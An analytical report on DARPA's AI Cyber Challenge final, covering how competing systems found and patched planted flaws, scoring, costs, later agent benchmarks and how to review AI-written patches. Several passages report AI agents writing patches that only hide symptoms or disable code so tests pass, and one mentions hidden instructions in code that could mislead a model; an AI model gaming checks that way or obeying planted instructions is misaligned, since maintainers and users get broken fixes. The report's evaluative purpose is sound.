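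The competition tested patches more strictly than is usual. In the semifinal, a cyber reasoning system (CRS) had to find a flaw itself before it could earn points for patching it. In the final, a patch had to stop every proof of vulnerability (PoV) for that flaw produced by any of the seven teams or the organisers. A patch that only rejected its own team's input would probably fail, because other teams had usually triggered the flaw differently. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), an interview-based comparison of the teams, reports that the company's CRS deliberately submitted PoVs that might break rivals' patches. A company that runs a single CRS has no rivals' PoVs to test its patches against, so it would have to fuzz the patched program or run a second system to get a comparable check.

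### What half-wrong output means for a maintainer

DARPA wanted the accuracy multiplier to stop teams from gaining points by brute force, and in extreme cases it did. A CRS that was right once in ten submissions lost two-thirds of its score. But the multiplier barely changed near its maximum, so a system could be wrong quite often before its ranking suffered.

A CRS that got 10 out of 20 patches wrong would have kept about 94 per cent of its points in the competition. If a maintainer needed an hour to judge each patch, 10 of the 20 hours would go on patches that nobody could use. The CRS could still save time overall, since writing the 10 good patches from scratch might have taken two weeks, but only if the maintainer recognised the bad ones. If the CRS were allowed to release its patches directly, all 10 bad ones would reach users. A high competition score is therefore weak evidence for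 letting a CRS release patches without review.

The multiplier also applied to each challenge separately, so many bad patches for one project did not lower the score on the next. But a maintainer who has rejected nine bad patches from a CRS may not read the tenth, even if it fixes a serious flaw. The curl project closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

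### Following a flaw in shadowsocks

One of the smaller challenges shows what a CRS does between receiving code and submitting a patch. Shadowsocks-libev is a program of about 19,000 lines of C that encrypts and forwards internet traffic. The organisers planted five flaws in one function, `json_parse_ex()`, which reads text in JSON, a common format for settings. Each flaw could make the function read one byte past the end of a block of memory. According to AIxCC's notes on the challenge, an attacker could use this to crash the program, and the organisers wanted to see whether a CRS could patch all the flaws. AIxCC says at least one flaw was newly written rather than copied from a known bug. Most of the seven systems would have handled these flaws in roughly the same steps.

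#### From source code to a proof

The CRS first compiles the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. Without these checks, the program would often read the extra byte and keep running with no visible error.

The system then has to choose where to look. Shadowsocks has only one harness, which passes JSON text to the parser, so the choice is fairly easy. In a program with millions of lines, static analysis may produce thousands of warnings. Theori (2025), the security company that built RoboDuck, found that about 99.9 per cent of the warnings from one such tool were false. RoboDuck therefore asked a language model to rate how likely each warning was to be real, for about a tenth of a cent, and had an agent investigate only the top fifth, for about 50 cents each. With 10,000 warnings, the ratings cost $10 and the investigations $1,000,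 compared with $5,000 for investigating them all. However, a real flaw with a poor rating gets no further attention.

Meanwhile, the CRS fuzzes the program. The fuzzer changes bytes in its inputs and keeps those that reach code no earlier input reached. Random changes rarely produce valid JSON, so many systems started from sample files that their teams had collected. Five of the seven also had a model read the harness and work out what inputs it takes. The model then usually wrote a short Python script to generate them.

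Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing on many processors could reach most of the flaws in shadowsocks, so models weren't really needed for this step. They also found that the organisers had meant this challenge to test patching and removing duplicates. Models helped more where an input had to satisfy a condition that random changes almost never meet, such as being correctly compressed or matching a particular text pattern.

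Suppose the fuzzer now produces a piece of JSON that breaks off in the middle of a value. The parser reads one byte too far looking for the next character, and the sanitizer stops the program. The CRS runs the input again before submitting it as a PoV, because a PoV that does not reproduce the crash counts as inaccurate. One rerun is not always enough. A planted flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried the input once threw away a valid PoV. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default.

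#### Removing duplicates

A fuzzer can soon produce hundreds of inputs that crash the parser. To avoid treating each as a separate flaw, a CRS usually compares stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program crashed. In shadowsocks, all five flaws were in the same function and differed only in the line number. Several systems grouped crashes by function or by general similarity and mistook the five flaws for one. They could lose 2 points for the missing PoV of each flaw they merged. If a CRS groups crashes too finely, it writes several patches for one flaw, and the extra ones count as inaccurate.

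#### From proof to patch

The sanitizer's report identifies the line of code that read too far. Root-cause analysis looks for the mistake that allowed this, which may be in a different file. In shadowsocks the mistake was nearby, in a parser that didn't check whether the text had ended. Four of the seven systems used a separate component for this analysis so that the model writing the patch could focus on the repair.

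The model then writes a patch, probably a condition that stops the parser from reading beyond the end of the text. The CRS compiles the patched program and replays the PoV. Six of the systems also ran the project's own tests if the organisers had supplied a way to run them. When a check fails, the CRS adds the error to the next prompt and the model tries again.

A finished patch can also help identify duplicates. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning CRS replayed other crashing inputs against each patched program. If an input no longer caused a crash, the system treated it as having the same root cause and did not request another patch for it. If the patch for the first overflow did not stop the other four crashes, the CRS still had to fix them.

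A weakness of this method is that disabling the parser would look like the best patch available, because it would stop all five crashes. Organisers and teams called such fixes "superman" defences or patches. The scoring guide forbids them and gives the example of a program that releases the same memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but the program would then use more and more memory until it ran out. Only good tests or a person can reliably tell such a patch from a real repair.

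Broad patches worked well in shadowsocks. Three systems noticed that a function repeated the same mistake and corrected every instance together. This fixed flaws for which they had no PoV, although two of the three normally needed one to write a patch. The scoring did not particularly reward this, because a patch earned up to 6 points whether it fixed one flaw or five. Many maintainers would probably prefer one such patch to five separate ones.

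Finally, the CRS submits the patch and bundles it with the PoV. The competition's server applies the patch, compiles the program and runs the tests. After the deadline, the organisers replay all the teams' PoVs, and people review the result.

### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

All seven systems combined language models with older tools, but the models had very different amounts of freedom. The table compares the three prize-winning systems, which cover most of that range, and shows what each spent in the final.

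| | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Team Atlanta, from three universities and Samsung Research | Trail of Bits | Theori |
| General approach | Many methods at once | A fixed workflow, with models for selected steps | Agents for most steps |
| Finding flaws | Several fuzzers, program analysis and agents | Fuzzing with model-written inputs, plus a PoV agent | Models and static analysis suggest flaws; fuzzing is a backup |
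| Writing patches | Eight different agents | Four agents in a fixed order | One main agent that can question another about the code |
| Patches without a PoV | No | No | Yes, within limits |
| Spending on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Spending on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |

#### Atlantis

Team Atlanta built its system, Atlantis, to include any method that found something the others missed. For C programs, Atlantis ran three well-known fuzzers in parallel and shared useful inputs among them. It also used symbolic execution, which calculates what input would make a program take a particular branch. Two of its eight patching agents were available for anyone to download. Atlantis was the only finalist to run a model that its team had trained further for the task.

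A system that combines agents has to choose among their patches. Atlantis accepted the first patch that passed its checks, because a more elaborate selection method could fail during six days without supervision. But some agents worked quickly by removing a function or making it return early, and their patches would often have arrived first. The team therefore put the agents in a fixed order, starting with those whose patches had most often been correct during development. Any organisation that lets several agents compete should watch for this problem, because the first patch to pass the tests may be the worst.

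Atlantis also had sensible built-in limits. It handled each challenge on separate machines, so a failure in one would not stop the others. Each component had its own key for the language models, with a spending cap, so a faulty one could not use up the whole budget. Such limits can also prevent good work. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and for one flaw in Wireshark, compiling the program took most of that time. Zhang and colleagues later showed that one of the system's agents could write the patch when it had more time.

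#### Buttercup

Trail of Bits based its system, Buttercup, on how its own experts work. Buttercup broke each challenge into a fixed series of small tasks and used models only where older tools were inadequate. For a patch, one agent analysed the root cause, another chose a strategy, a third wrote the code and a fourth examined failures and suggested corrections. Before submitting a patch, the system replayed up to 15 proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) for each sanitizer.

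With tasks this small, the team thought it did not need the most expensive reasoning models. Buttercup nevertheless sent its models 12.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) during the final, about three times as many as Atlantis. The fixed workflow helps anyone who has to set authority limits, because a reviewer can see in advance which step each model performs and what happens to its output, almost as with a playbook.

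Trail of Bits says Buttercup is ready for production and can run on a laptop. That may be true of the current version, but the final does not demonstrate it, because the competing systems ran on cloud clusters and could spend hundreds of dollars on each challenge. Zhang and colleagues see this difference in resources as an obstacle for small projects that want to adopt the systems.

#### RoboDuck

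Theori wanted a system that would improve whenever language models did, so it let agents do as much as possible. Its system, RoboDuck, keeps a list of suspected flaws. For each one that survives its filters, three agents based on different models try to produce a PoV at the same time, and when one succeeds the system stops the other two. These agents cannot read the source code directly, so they send questions to another agent that can, and they use a separate agent to run a debugger.

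Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes how the company's system handled a flaw in the database program SQLite. The system started from a vague, low-confidence report of a write beyond the end of a memory block. An agent confirmed the report and added detail, and after that the flaw was easy to trigger. Theori thinks the flaw would have been very hard for a fuzzer to find without guidance on what to look for.

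Zhang and colleagues found agents for writing PoVs in five of the seven systems, so Theori was wrong to suggest that no other team used models to write them directly. RoboDuck was unusual mainly in how much of the work depended on these agents.

RoboDuck gave its agents more freedom but still limited their tools. The agents read code through a set of dedicated functions and could not run arbitrary commands to do so. The team also rented a fixed number of machines instead of letting the system add more as needed, partly because no engineer could watch over it. Both choices make an agent's behaviour easier to predict without dictating each step, and a company could copy them at little cost.

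The scores reflected breakdowns and submission tactics as well as design, so the three systems' ranking does not prove which design is best.

### Patching without a proof

Sometimes a flaw is easy to recognise in the code but hard to trigger. One planted flaw in curl could be reached only by a correctly encrypted and encoded input, which none of the seven systems managed to produce. A CRS can still write a patch for a flaw it cannot trigger. The final's rules allowed this, and RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse did it.

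Without a proof of vulnerability (PoV), the cyber reasoning system (CRS) loses its best check on a patch, which is to rerun an attack that used to succeed and confirm that it now fails. The CRS can still confirm that the patched program compiles and passes the tests, but a patch for a flaw that never existed would pass those checks too.

All three systems therefore limited the number of unproven patches and waited before submitting them. The delay left more time to find a PoV, which the system could use to test the patch properly. But waiting also lowered their scores, as the table shows for a 12-hour challenge.

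| System | When it submitted unproven patches | Other limits | Most a patch could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | After at least 45 minutes | Its proven patches had to be succeeding | 5.8 points |
| FuzzingBrain | After half the time | A model judged the patch; 25 seconds of fuzzing | 4.5 points |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | Several models voted | 3.1 points |

Theori's RoboDuck began writing patches while its other agents were still looking for a proof of vulnerability (PoV). When they found one, the system replayed it against the existing patch and tried again if the program still crashed. Many patches written without a PoV were therefore tested later. For those that remained untested, Trail of Bits reports that Theori used a mathematical model and allowed at most two unproven patches for each proven one.

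Under the scoring formula, this was a reasonable bet. Suppose RoboDuck has proved, patched and bundled one flaw almost instantly, which makes three accurate submissions worth 12 points. If it then adds two unproven patches and both are wrong, r falls to 3/5, the multiplier becomes 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974, and the system loses about 0.3 points. If one of the two is right, it gains almost 6. On average, the gamble is therefore worth taking even if each unproven patch has only about a 3 per cent chance of being correct.

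Other teams were more cautious. Atlantis could write patches without a PoV, but Team Atlanta switched this function off before the final to protect its accuracy. RoboDuck lost more points to inaccurate submissions than any other system, although most of its errors came in bursts on a few challenges, and duplicates may have contributed as much as guesses.

If a maintainer needs an hour to judge a patch and a correct one saves eight hours of work, a patch is worth reading only when it has at least a one-in-eight chance of being right, about four times the threshold that made sense in the competition. The teams have published their systems as open source, with settings chosen for DARPA's scoring formula. A company should change those settings before the first run. It could require a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for every patch sent to a maintainer and keep unproven patches in a separate list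 for its own security staff to examine when they have time.

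## What the competition's results show

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. Many reports of the final give lower percentages, because the organisers first announced the wrong number of planted flaws.

### The totals and their corrections

At the award ceremony at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025, DARPA's programme manager, Carney, reported that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). These figures are in the slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The organisers then recounted and found that they had planted only 63 flaws, so DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86 and 68 per cent, with an editor's note explaining the change. The 68 per cent is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA wrongly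 describes it as a share of those identified. The systems patched 80 per cent of the flaws they identified.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The systems improved much more at finding flaws than at patching the ones they found. Better engineering and better models probably explain part of the improvement, but each system also had more time per challenge and about nine times as much money for models. The software differed too. The semifinal used five projects, including the Linux kernel, and AIxCC counted 11 patches for C code and 4 for Java.

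The totals count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, but a company would normally run only one system. Atlantis, the winner, proved 43 flaws and patched 31 of them, according to Kim and colleagues. Buttercup, in second place, found 28 and patched 19, according to Trail of Bits. Even if all of these were planted flaws, Atlantis patched about half of the 63 planted flaws and Buttercup less than a third.

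The count of real flaws, which nobody had planted, has also changed. DARPA first announced 18 flaws, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. Carney's slides show that all 11 patches were for Java and that the systems wrote three of them without a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, counts 27, all of which engineers reproduced.

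Not all 27 were security problems. The Apache POI project, whose software reads Office documents, warns users to expect any kind of exception when processing a file, so it does not treat exceptions as vulnerabilities. Maintainers had already fixed some of the other flaws, probably because the teams had given them fuzzing harnesses that rediscovered the same bugs. The totals therefore count reproducible faults, not all of which an attacker could have used.

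### What $152 and 45 minutes measure

DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 "per competition task". Carney's slides define this as the cost of one "task success", which could be a proof of vulnerability (PoV), a patch, a verdict on a static-analysis report or a bundle. A system that proved, patched and bundled a single flaw therefore had three successes, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw.

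The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. At DARPA's figure of $152 per success, that would pay for about 2,360 successes. But the submission statistics in Zhang and colleagues' analysis imply only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates, which would make each success look much cheaper.

| What the $359,000 is divided by | Number | Cost of each |
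|---|---|---|
| Successes implied by DARPA's figure | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions, without duplicates | about 430 | about $830 |
| Distinct planted flaws found | 54 | about $6,600 |
| Distinct planted flaws patched | 43 | about $8,300 |

The $8,300 figure overstates the cost for a company that runs one system, because it includes the cost of seven systems doing the same work. Atlantis spent about $3,300 per correct patch, Buttercup $2,100 and RoboDuck $1,600. Those amounts cover only cloud computing and models, not the $2 million that each finalist received for development or the wages of the experts who checked the patches.

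If a security engineer costs $100 an hour and takes 40 hours to find, prove and fix a flaw, the work costs $4,000, about twice what Buttercup spent. That saving is worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the factor of 26 that a price of $152 would suggest, and reviewing the patch would reduce it further.

The 45-minute figure is an average time to patch. It is unclear when timing started, because Carney's slides mention only patching, while a DARPA podcast describes the figure as the time to find and patch a flaw. Timing stopped when the patch reached the competition's server, so the figure excludes review, release and installation. It also leaves out the 20 planted flaws that no system patched. If a maintainer takes a week to review a patch, cutting the time to write it from two hours to 45 minutes makes little difference to how long users stay exposed.

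### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta scored almost 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits. The table gives each system's result, with the numbers of correct PoVs and patches calculated from Zhang and colleagues' submission statistics.

| System | Score | Correct PoVs | Correct patches | Spending | Main trouble during the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 | Did no work on one Java project |
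| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 | Scored little after the third phase |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 | Scored little after the fourth phase; many wrong submissions |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 | Many wrong submissions |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 | Wrong setting for its model budget |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 | A bug in submitting patches |
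| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | Its scheduler crashed |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Buttercup and RoboDuck kept up with Atlantis early on, and Atlantis built most of its lead after they had faltered. BugBuster proved the existence of nearly as many flaws as Atlantis, the winner, but finished sixth because a bug stopped most of its patches from earning points. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well each system could find or repair flaws under better conditions.

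The causes of the failures are partly guesswork, since the teams uploaded only selected records of what their systems did. The most likely cause of the problems with Buttercup and RoboDuck is Wireshark, which was introduced in the third phase. Its 47 harnesses each took up about 21 gigabytes once compiled, or roughly a terabyte in all. A system that did not manage its storage carefully would have filled its disks. During the third phase, RoboDuck was still reporting model activity on first-phase projects, so it may not have been clearing away finished work.

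Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. The system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) for a single flaw and accomplished almost nothing else. On a real project, that many reports of one bug could overwhelm a maintainer, even if each was accurate.

Atlantis failed in a way that would have been harder to notice. On Apache POI, which contained seven of the 63 planted flaws, it kept sending its regular signal that it was running but did no work. A company that monitored only this signal would have believed the system was examining its code. As with the health check for the online shop, monitoring has to measure the work itself, for example by occasionally planting a known flaw and checking that the system reports it.

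Team Atlanta also came close to a much worse failure. When writing patches, its program skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path to avoid altering the test harnesses. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names, which could have made the program skip entire projects. The scored projects did not use that prefix, but the team could not have known this beforehand. The team credits its reliability largely to running several independently built bug-finding systems, so that if one failed, the others could continue.

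Six days without human help was a severe test of reliability, and most of the systems failed it in some way, even though their teams had spent a year preparing and had completed three practice rounds. A system that stopped during the competition only lost points, but an autonomous defender that stops on a live network leaves attacks unanswered, and people who have come to rely on it may not be watching.

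### How wrong submissions cost Theori second place

Before accuracy penalties, Theori's RoboDuck had 227.0 points and Buttercup had 220.0. RoboDuck then lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, while Buttercup lost 0.6, so RoboDuck finished third, 8.7 points behind Buttercup. Second place paid $3 million and third paid $1.5 million, so the penalties cost Theori $1.5 million. They changed no other positions, although FuzzingBrain lost 13.5 points.

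Only 44.4 per cent of RoboDuck's submissions were correct, which reduced its score by about 7 per cent. Team Atlanta calculated a reduction of nearly 10 per cent (a multiplier of 0.9044) by applying the scoring formula to that overall rate, but the organisers applied the formula to each challenge separately.

### How much simple methods could do

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the 63 planted flaws simpler tools could find or patch. They ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, with 16 processor cores for each harness and up to six hours per run, and found 34 flaws over three runs. For patching, they gave two basic agents a working PoV and the crash report for each flaw. MultiRetrieval, one of the agents inside Atlantis, correctly fixed 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, fixed 33. Between them they fixed 36, counting only patches that experts judged correct.

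The figures from this test and from the final can be combined to show where the competition systems added something.

| Who succeeded | Flaws found | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| Both the simple methods and a competition system | 32 | 27 |
| Only a competition system | 22 | 16 |
| Only the simple methods | 2 | 9 |
| Nobody | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 63 |

The simple methods had considerable advantages. The fuzzers ran only on harnesses known to contain a flaw, and the patching agents did not have to find the flaws. Neither had to share machines with dozens of other jobs or decide when to give up. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only these methods could have finished in the top three. Nobody has built and entered such a system, but the conclusion is plausible given how many points the finalists lost to breakdowns.

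The basic agents patched nine flaws that none of the competition systems did, which supports the same view. The competition systems had similar agents, so most of these failures probably came from missing PoVs, overloaded schedules and crashes. A buyer comparing two systems should therefore ask how each handles a full disk or a slow build, as well as which model it uses.

#### Where language models helped

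Of the 22 flaws that the competition systems found and the fuzzers missed, 14 were in Java. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect highly structured input, such as XML, and many of their planted flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the system a proposed change to the code. A model can read the change, work out what might go wrong and write an input to trigger it. Sometimes it had to follow function pointers, which determine the next function to call only while the program is running. Triggering other flaws required a valid PDF with an embedded form, or a spreadsheet that made the program contact another server.

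The researchers did not rerun the systems without their language models, so they cannot prove that the models accounted for the results. Their best evidence is that Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus language models, all found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Longer fuzzing runs might also have found some of those flaws.

#### Flaws that defeated everyone

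Two of the flaws that nobody proved were in curl. Reaching either one required getting through several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models made mistakes at those steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a model use tools to check each step.

Most of the others were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. Six flaws that could be reached through one harness there made the program hang or exhaust its memory. Whenever the fuzzer hit an easily reached hang, it got no further, so it missed the deeper flaws. No system tried the obvious remedy of temporarily patching the first hang and continuing the search.

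Seven of the 11 flaws that nobody patched were also in Java. Four were infinite loops, and another was a text pattern that takes extremely long to evaluate on certain inputs. A crash usually produces a stack trace that shows the patching agent where to start, but a hang gives much less information, and most of the systems had no other good way to find the cause.

### What the final could not test

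The planted flaws may have been easier than real ones. In *AIxCC curl details*, curl's maintainer called the six flaws planted in curl "rather straight forward". Three were nearly identical mistakes in the code for network protocols that the organisers had invented. The maintainer suspected that many current tools would find the flaws and wanted harder ones in future competitions, but had not looked closely at other projects. All seven systems still failed on two of the six, because a mistake that a programmer easily recognises can be very hard to trigger.

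Later discoveries partly answer this concern. According to Woeste, FuzzingBrain has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these and patched 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Maintainers have fixed nine of those vulnerabilities and confirmed eight more. The systems can find real flaws in software that people use, but nobody can calculate a success rate from these numbers without knowing how many false reports the systems produced and how many flaws they missed.

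Every scored project came with harnesses, so the final provides no evidence about software that nobody has prepared for fuzzing. DARPA has released SHERPA, a tool that generates harnesses automatically, which may eventually reduce this gap.

Nobody attacked the systems during the round. Rivals' PoVs made the patches harder to get right, but no one hid instructions in the code to mislead a model, as a malicious contributor to an open-source project could. The final's results therefore don't show how often an attacker could make a system ignore a flaw or write a patch that adds one.

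The final also had no live network, so no system had to decide whether an alert was real, isolate a computer or disable an account, and mistakes did not interrupt anyone's service. A high score is evidence that a system can find and patch flaws in source code, but it offers almost no support for letting that system, or the same model, take containment actions.

Finally, each system ran only once in the scored round. A second round with different projects might have filled different disks and produced another ranking. Kim and colleagues' patching component repaired 84 of 92 flaws (91 per cent) in the team's own tests, but 31 of 43 (72 per cent) in the final. The flaws differed, so the change in conditions may not explain the whole drop, but a buyer should expect a similar drop when moving from a supplier's tests to their own code.

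### What the models of 2026 can do

The finalists mostly used models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well out of date. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of newer models and coding agents on the same 63 planted flaws. The best combination fixed about 45 correctly and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of agent.

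One ordinary coding agent in early 2026 thus repaired slightly more of these flaws than all seven competition systems together had in 2025. The comparison favours the newer agent because it received a PoV for every flaw, including those that no system had found in the final. Team Atlanta also ran each combination only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. But the agents used their default settings without special preparation, while the finalists had spent a year building their systems.

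Results are weaker when the crash report does not point to the code that needs fixing. *Prism* (2026), which coordinates several teams of agents, fixed 77 of 92 flaws from AIxCC (84 per cent). In 21 of the 92, the code that needed fixing did not appear in the stack trace, and Prism fixed 13 of those (62 per cent).

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test entirely from such cases, with 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Models may have memorised published fixes, and on an older public test about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. The researchers therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code. To pass, a patch also had to stop related attacks and leave the program's normal output unchanged.

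OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the most, 59 per cent, close to Prism's result on the similar AIxCC flaws. The three prize-winning systems did worse, although the researchers gave them current models too. Atlantis, with up to four times the budget, solved 48 per cent, Buttercup 43 per cent and RoboDuck 30 per cent.

Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the systems' age. The builders had added fixed steps to compensate for models that planned badly, and those steps now get in the way. For example, one of Atlantis's agents may change only one function in each patch. Buttercup often failed to find the relevant code, and RoboDuck sometimes stopped because its model's confidence was too low. A company considering one of the open-source systems should therefore first compare it with an ordinary coding agent. The fixed steps may still be worth keeping because they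 are predictable.

Raising the spending limit for Codex from $5 to $25 per flaw increased its success rate only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent. Of the 213 tasks, 67 went unsolved by all 11 agents tested. For a hard flaw, a company would probably do better to bring in an engineer after the first few dollars than to let the agent keep trying.

Agents do worse still when they have to find the flaw as well as repair it. *SecProbe* (2026) tested this on 353 tasks and counted only complete repairs as a pass. The best model, GLM-5.3, passed 28 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 26 per cent. Average scores with partial credit ranged from 51 to 76 out of 100, so the agents often fixed only part of the problem.

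Both tests date from September 2026 and already lag behind the newest models. In AISI's Zero Energy test, OpenAI's next models were far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking a network. This suggests they would also be better at finding flaws in code, but it is weaker evidence about repairing those flaws, because an attacker does not have to keep the program working for its users.

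## Reviewing and releasing patches written by AI

A patch can compile, stop the known attack and pass the project's tests, yet still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happened when they gave two basic agents the planted flaws from AIxCC. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of them (38 per cent) wrong. They judged 26 of 57 (46 per cent) wrong for MultiRetrieval, the agent taken from Atlantis.

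The best competition systems did better. About 16 per cent of the patches Atlantis submitted and 21 per cent of Buttercup's were wrong, compared with 68 per cent for RoboDuck and 77 per cent for FuzzingBrain. Most of those errors came in bursts on one or two challenges, and some of the rejected patches may have correctly repaired a flaw the system had already fixed. Such duplicates waste a maintainer's time but do not endanger users.

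### How a wrong patch passes the tests

Some patches hide the symptom without fixing the flaw. Several flaws planted in PDFBox made the program loop forever, and agents often responded by adding a fixed limit on how many times the loop could run. This stopped the program from hanging on the test file, but the mistake that caused the endless loop remained, and a long, legitimate document might now hit the limit.

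Other patches fix only part of the flaw. Mongoose, a networking library, has a second copy of its code merged into one large file. The crash reports listed the separate files, so agents repaired those and missed the merged copy.

A patch can also change what the program does for ordinary users. One flaw planted in Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, let a malicious archive use a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to write outside the chosen folder. The right repair was to check where each link led. One agent instead rewrote relative links as absolute paths, so the links would break if anyone later moved the unpacked folder.

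Finally, a patch can add a new bug. In systemd, an agent stopped a crash by deleting an instruction that released memory, which caused a memory leak. In shadowsocks, a patch added an extra instruction that made part of the encoding code unreachable.

Agents make many of these mistakes because they lack knowledge of the project. Wireshark, for example, records both the length stated in a network packet and the length of the data that arrived. An attacker controls the stated length, but the agents' patches still relied on it.

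### What newer models get wrong

The newer combinations of model and coding agent that Team Atlanta tested in 2026 had the same problem at a lower rate. The researchers read all 630 patches by hand. About 20 per cent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong in the best combination, and about 40 per cent in the weakest.

The automatic checks did not distinguish the best combination from the weakest. The best produced about 45 correct fixes, which implies that about 56 of its patches passed the checks. The weakest produced 36, which implies that about 60 passed. These figures are rough, but a company that compared the agents by pass rate might well have chosen the worse one.

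Team Atlanta also sorted the 145 wrong patches by type, counting some under more than one heading. The most common error, found in 55 patches, was changing the program's normal behaviour. Thirty-eight patches treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak or incomplete. In 15 cases the agent chose the wrong kind of defence. The logging library Log4j, for instance, had a dangerous look-up feature that needed switching off, but many agents only restricted it to certain protocols.

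Agents do much worse on complicated flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers six recent, serious flaws whose real fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model had apparently looked for the published fix. Of the rest, 26 per cent repaired the flaw cleanly, 20 per cent repaired it but changed unrelated behaviour, and 54 per cent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

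1Password chose these flaws for their difficulty and gave the models some false information, so 26 per cent is not a forecast for everyday bugs. That figure also covers every patch, whereas Team Atlanta's error rates cover only patches that had passed the tests. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the two models did most of the grading themselves and that people reviewed the cases where they disagreed. 1Password acknowledges criticism that its constraints may have limited the agents' performance.

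Each attempt cost $2 to $3 in model use, and about one patch in four was clean, so a clean patch cost roughly $10. Working out which patch is clean costs more than generating all four.

### Reviewing a patch step by step

Reviewers can catch many of these errors by running checks in a fixed order, starting with those that take the least effort. The Commons Compress patch that rewrote links shows what each check can and cannot catch.

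The reviewer first reproduces the flaw by running the PoV on the version of the program that people use, without the patch. If the archive no longer writes outside its folder, somebody has probably fixed the flaw already. The reviewer also checks the project's security policy at this stage, because some projects do not count certain crashes as vulnerabilities.

The next step is to confirm the cause by tracing the program back from the visible failure to the point where it first went wrong. A patch far from that point is suspect. Team Atlanta's agents, for example, cleared a faulty pointer where the program crashed, although the shared function that should have set it was elsewhere. It helps to confirm the cause before the agent writes anything. In 1Password's tests, 31 per cent of patches were clean when the models had only correct information about the flaw and its repair, but 15 per cent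 were clean when the models were misinformed about the cause or the direction of the fix.

The reviewer then tries varied PoVs. For Commons Compress, these might include a link that leads to another link, or the same trick in a different archive format. More than a third of the patches that 1Password's graders counted as full repairs were fragile in this respect, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left it in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that executes expressions. The models often neutralised certain characters in the input, but a proper fix replaces the component with a restricted one.

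After that, the reviewer fuzzes the patched program, starting from the PoVs, to look for unanticipated variants of the attack. Artiphishell did this for five minutes per patch. Zhang and colleagues gave their fuzzers up to six hours to find the original flaws, so five minutes will catch only close variants of the known attack. A company without a competition deadline can run the fuzzer overnight.

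These steps might not catch the rewritten links, because nothing crashes and the attack fails as it should. To catch them, the reviewer has to run the old and new versions on a few thousand ordinary archives and use a script to list every difference in the unpacked results. Comparing converted images could also have revealed the mistake in one patch to the image library libavif, which produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures. A difference on harmless input is either a necessary part of the repair or a mistake. This check targets the most common error in Team Atlanta's results, but none of the seven finalists appears to have used it beyond running the project's own tests.

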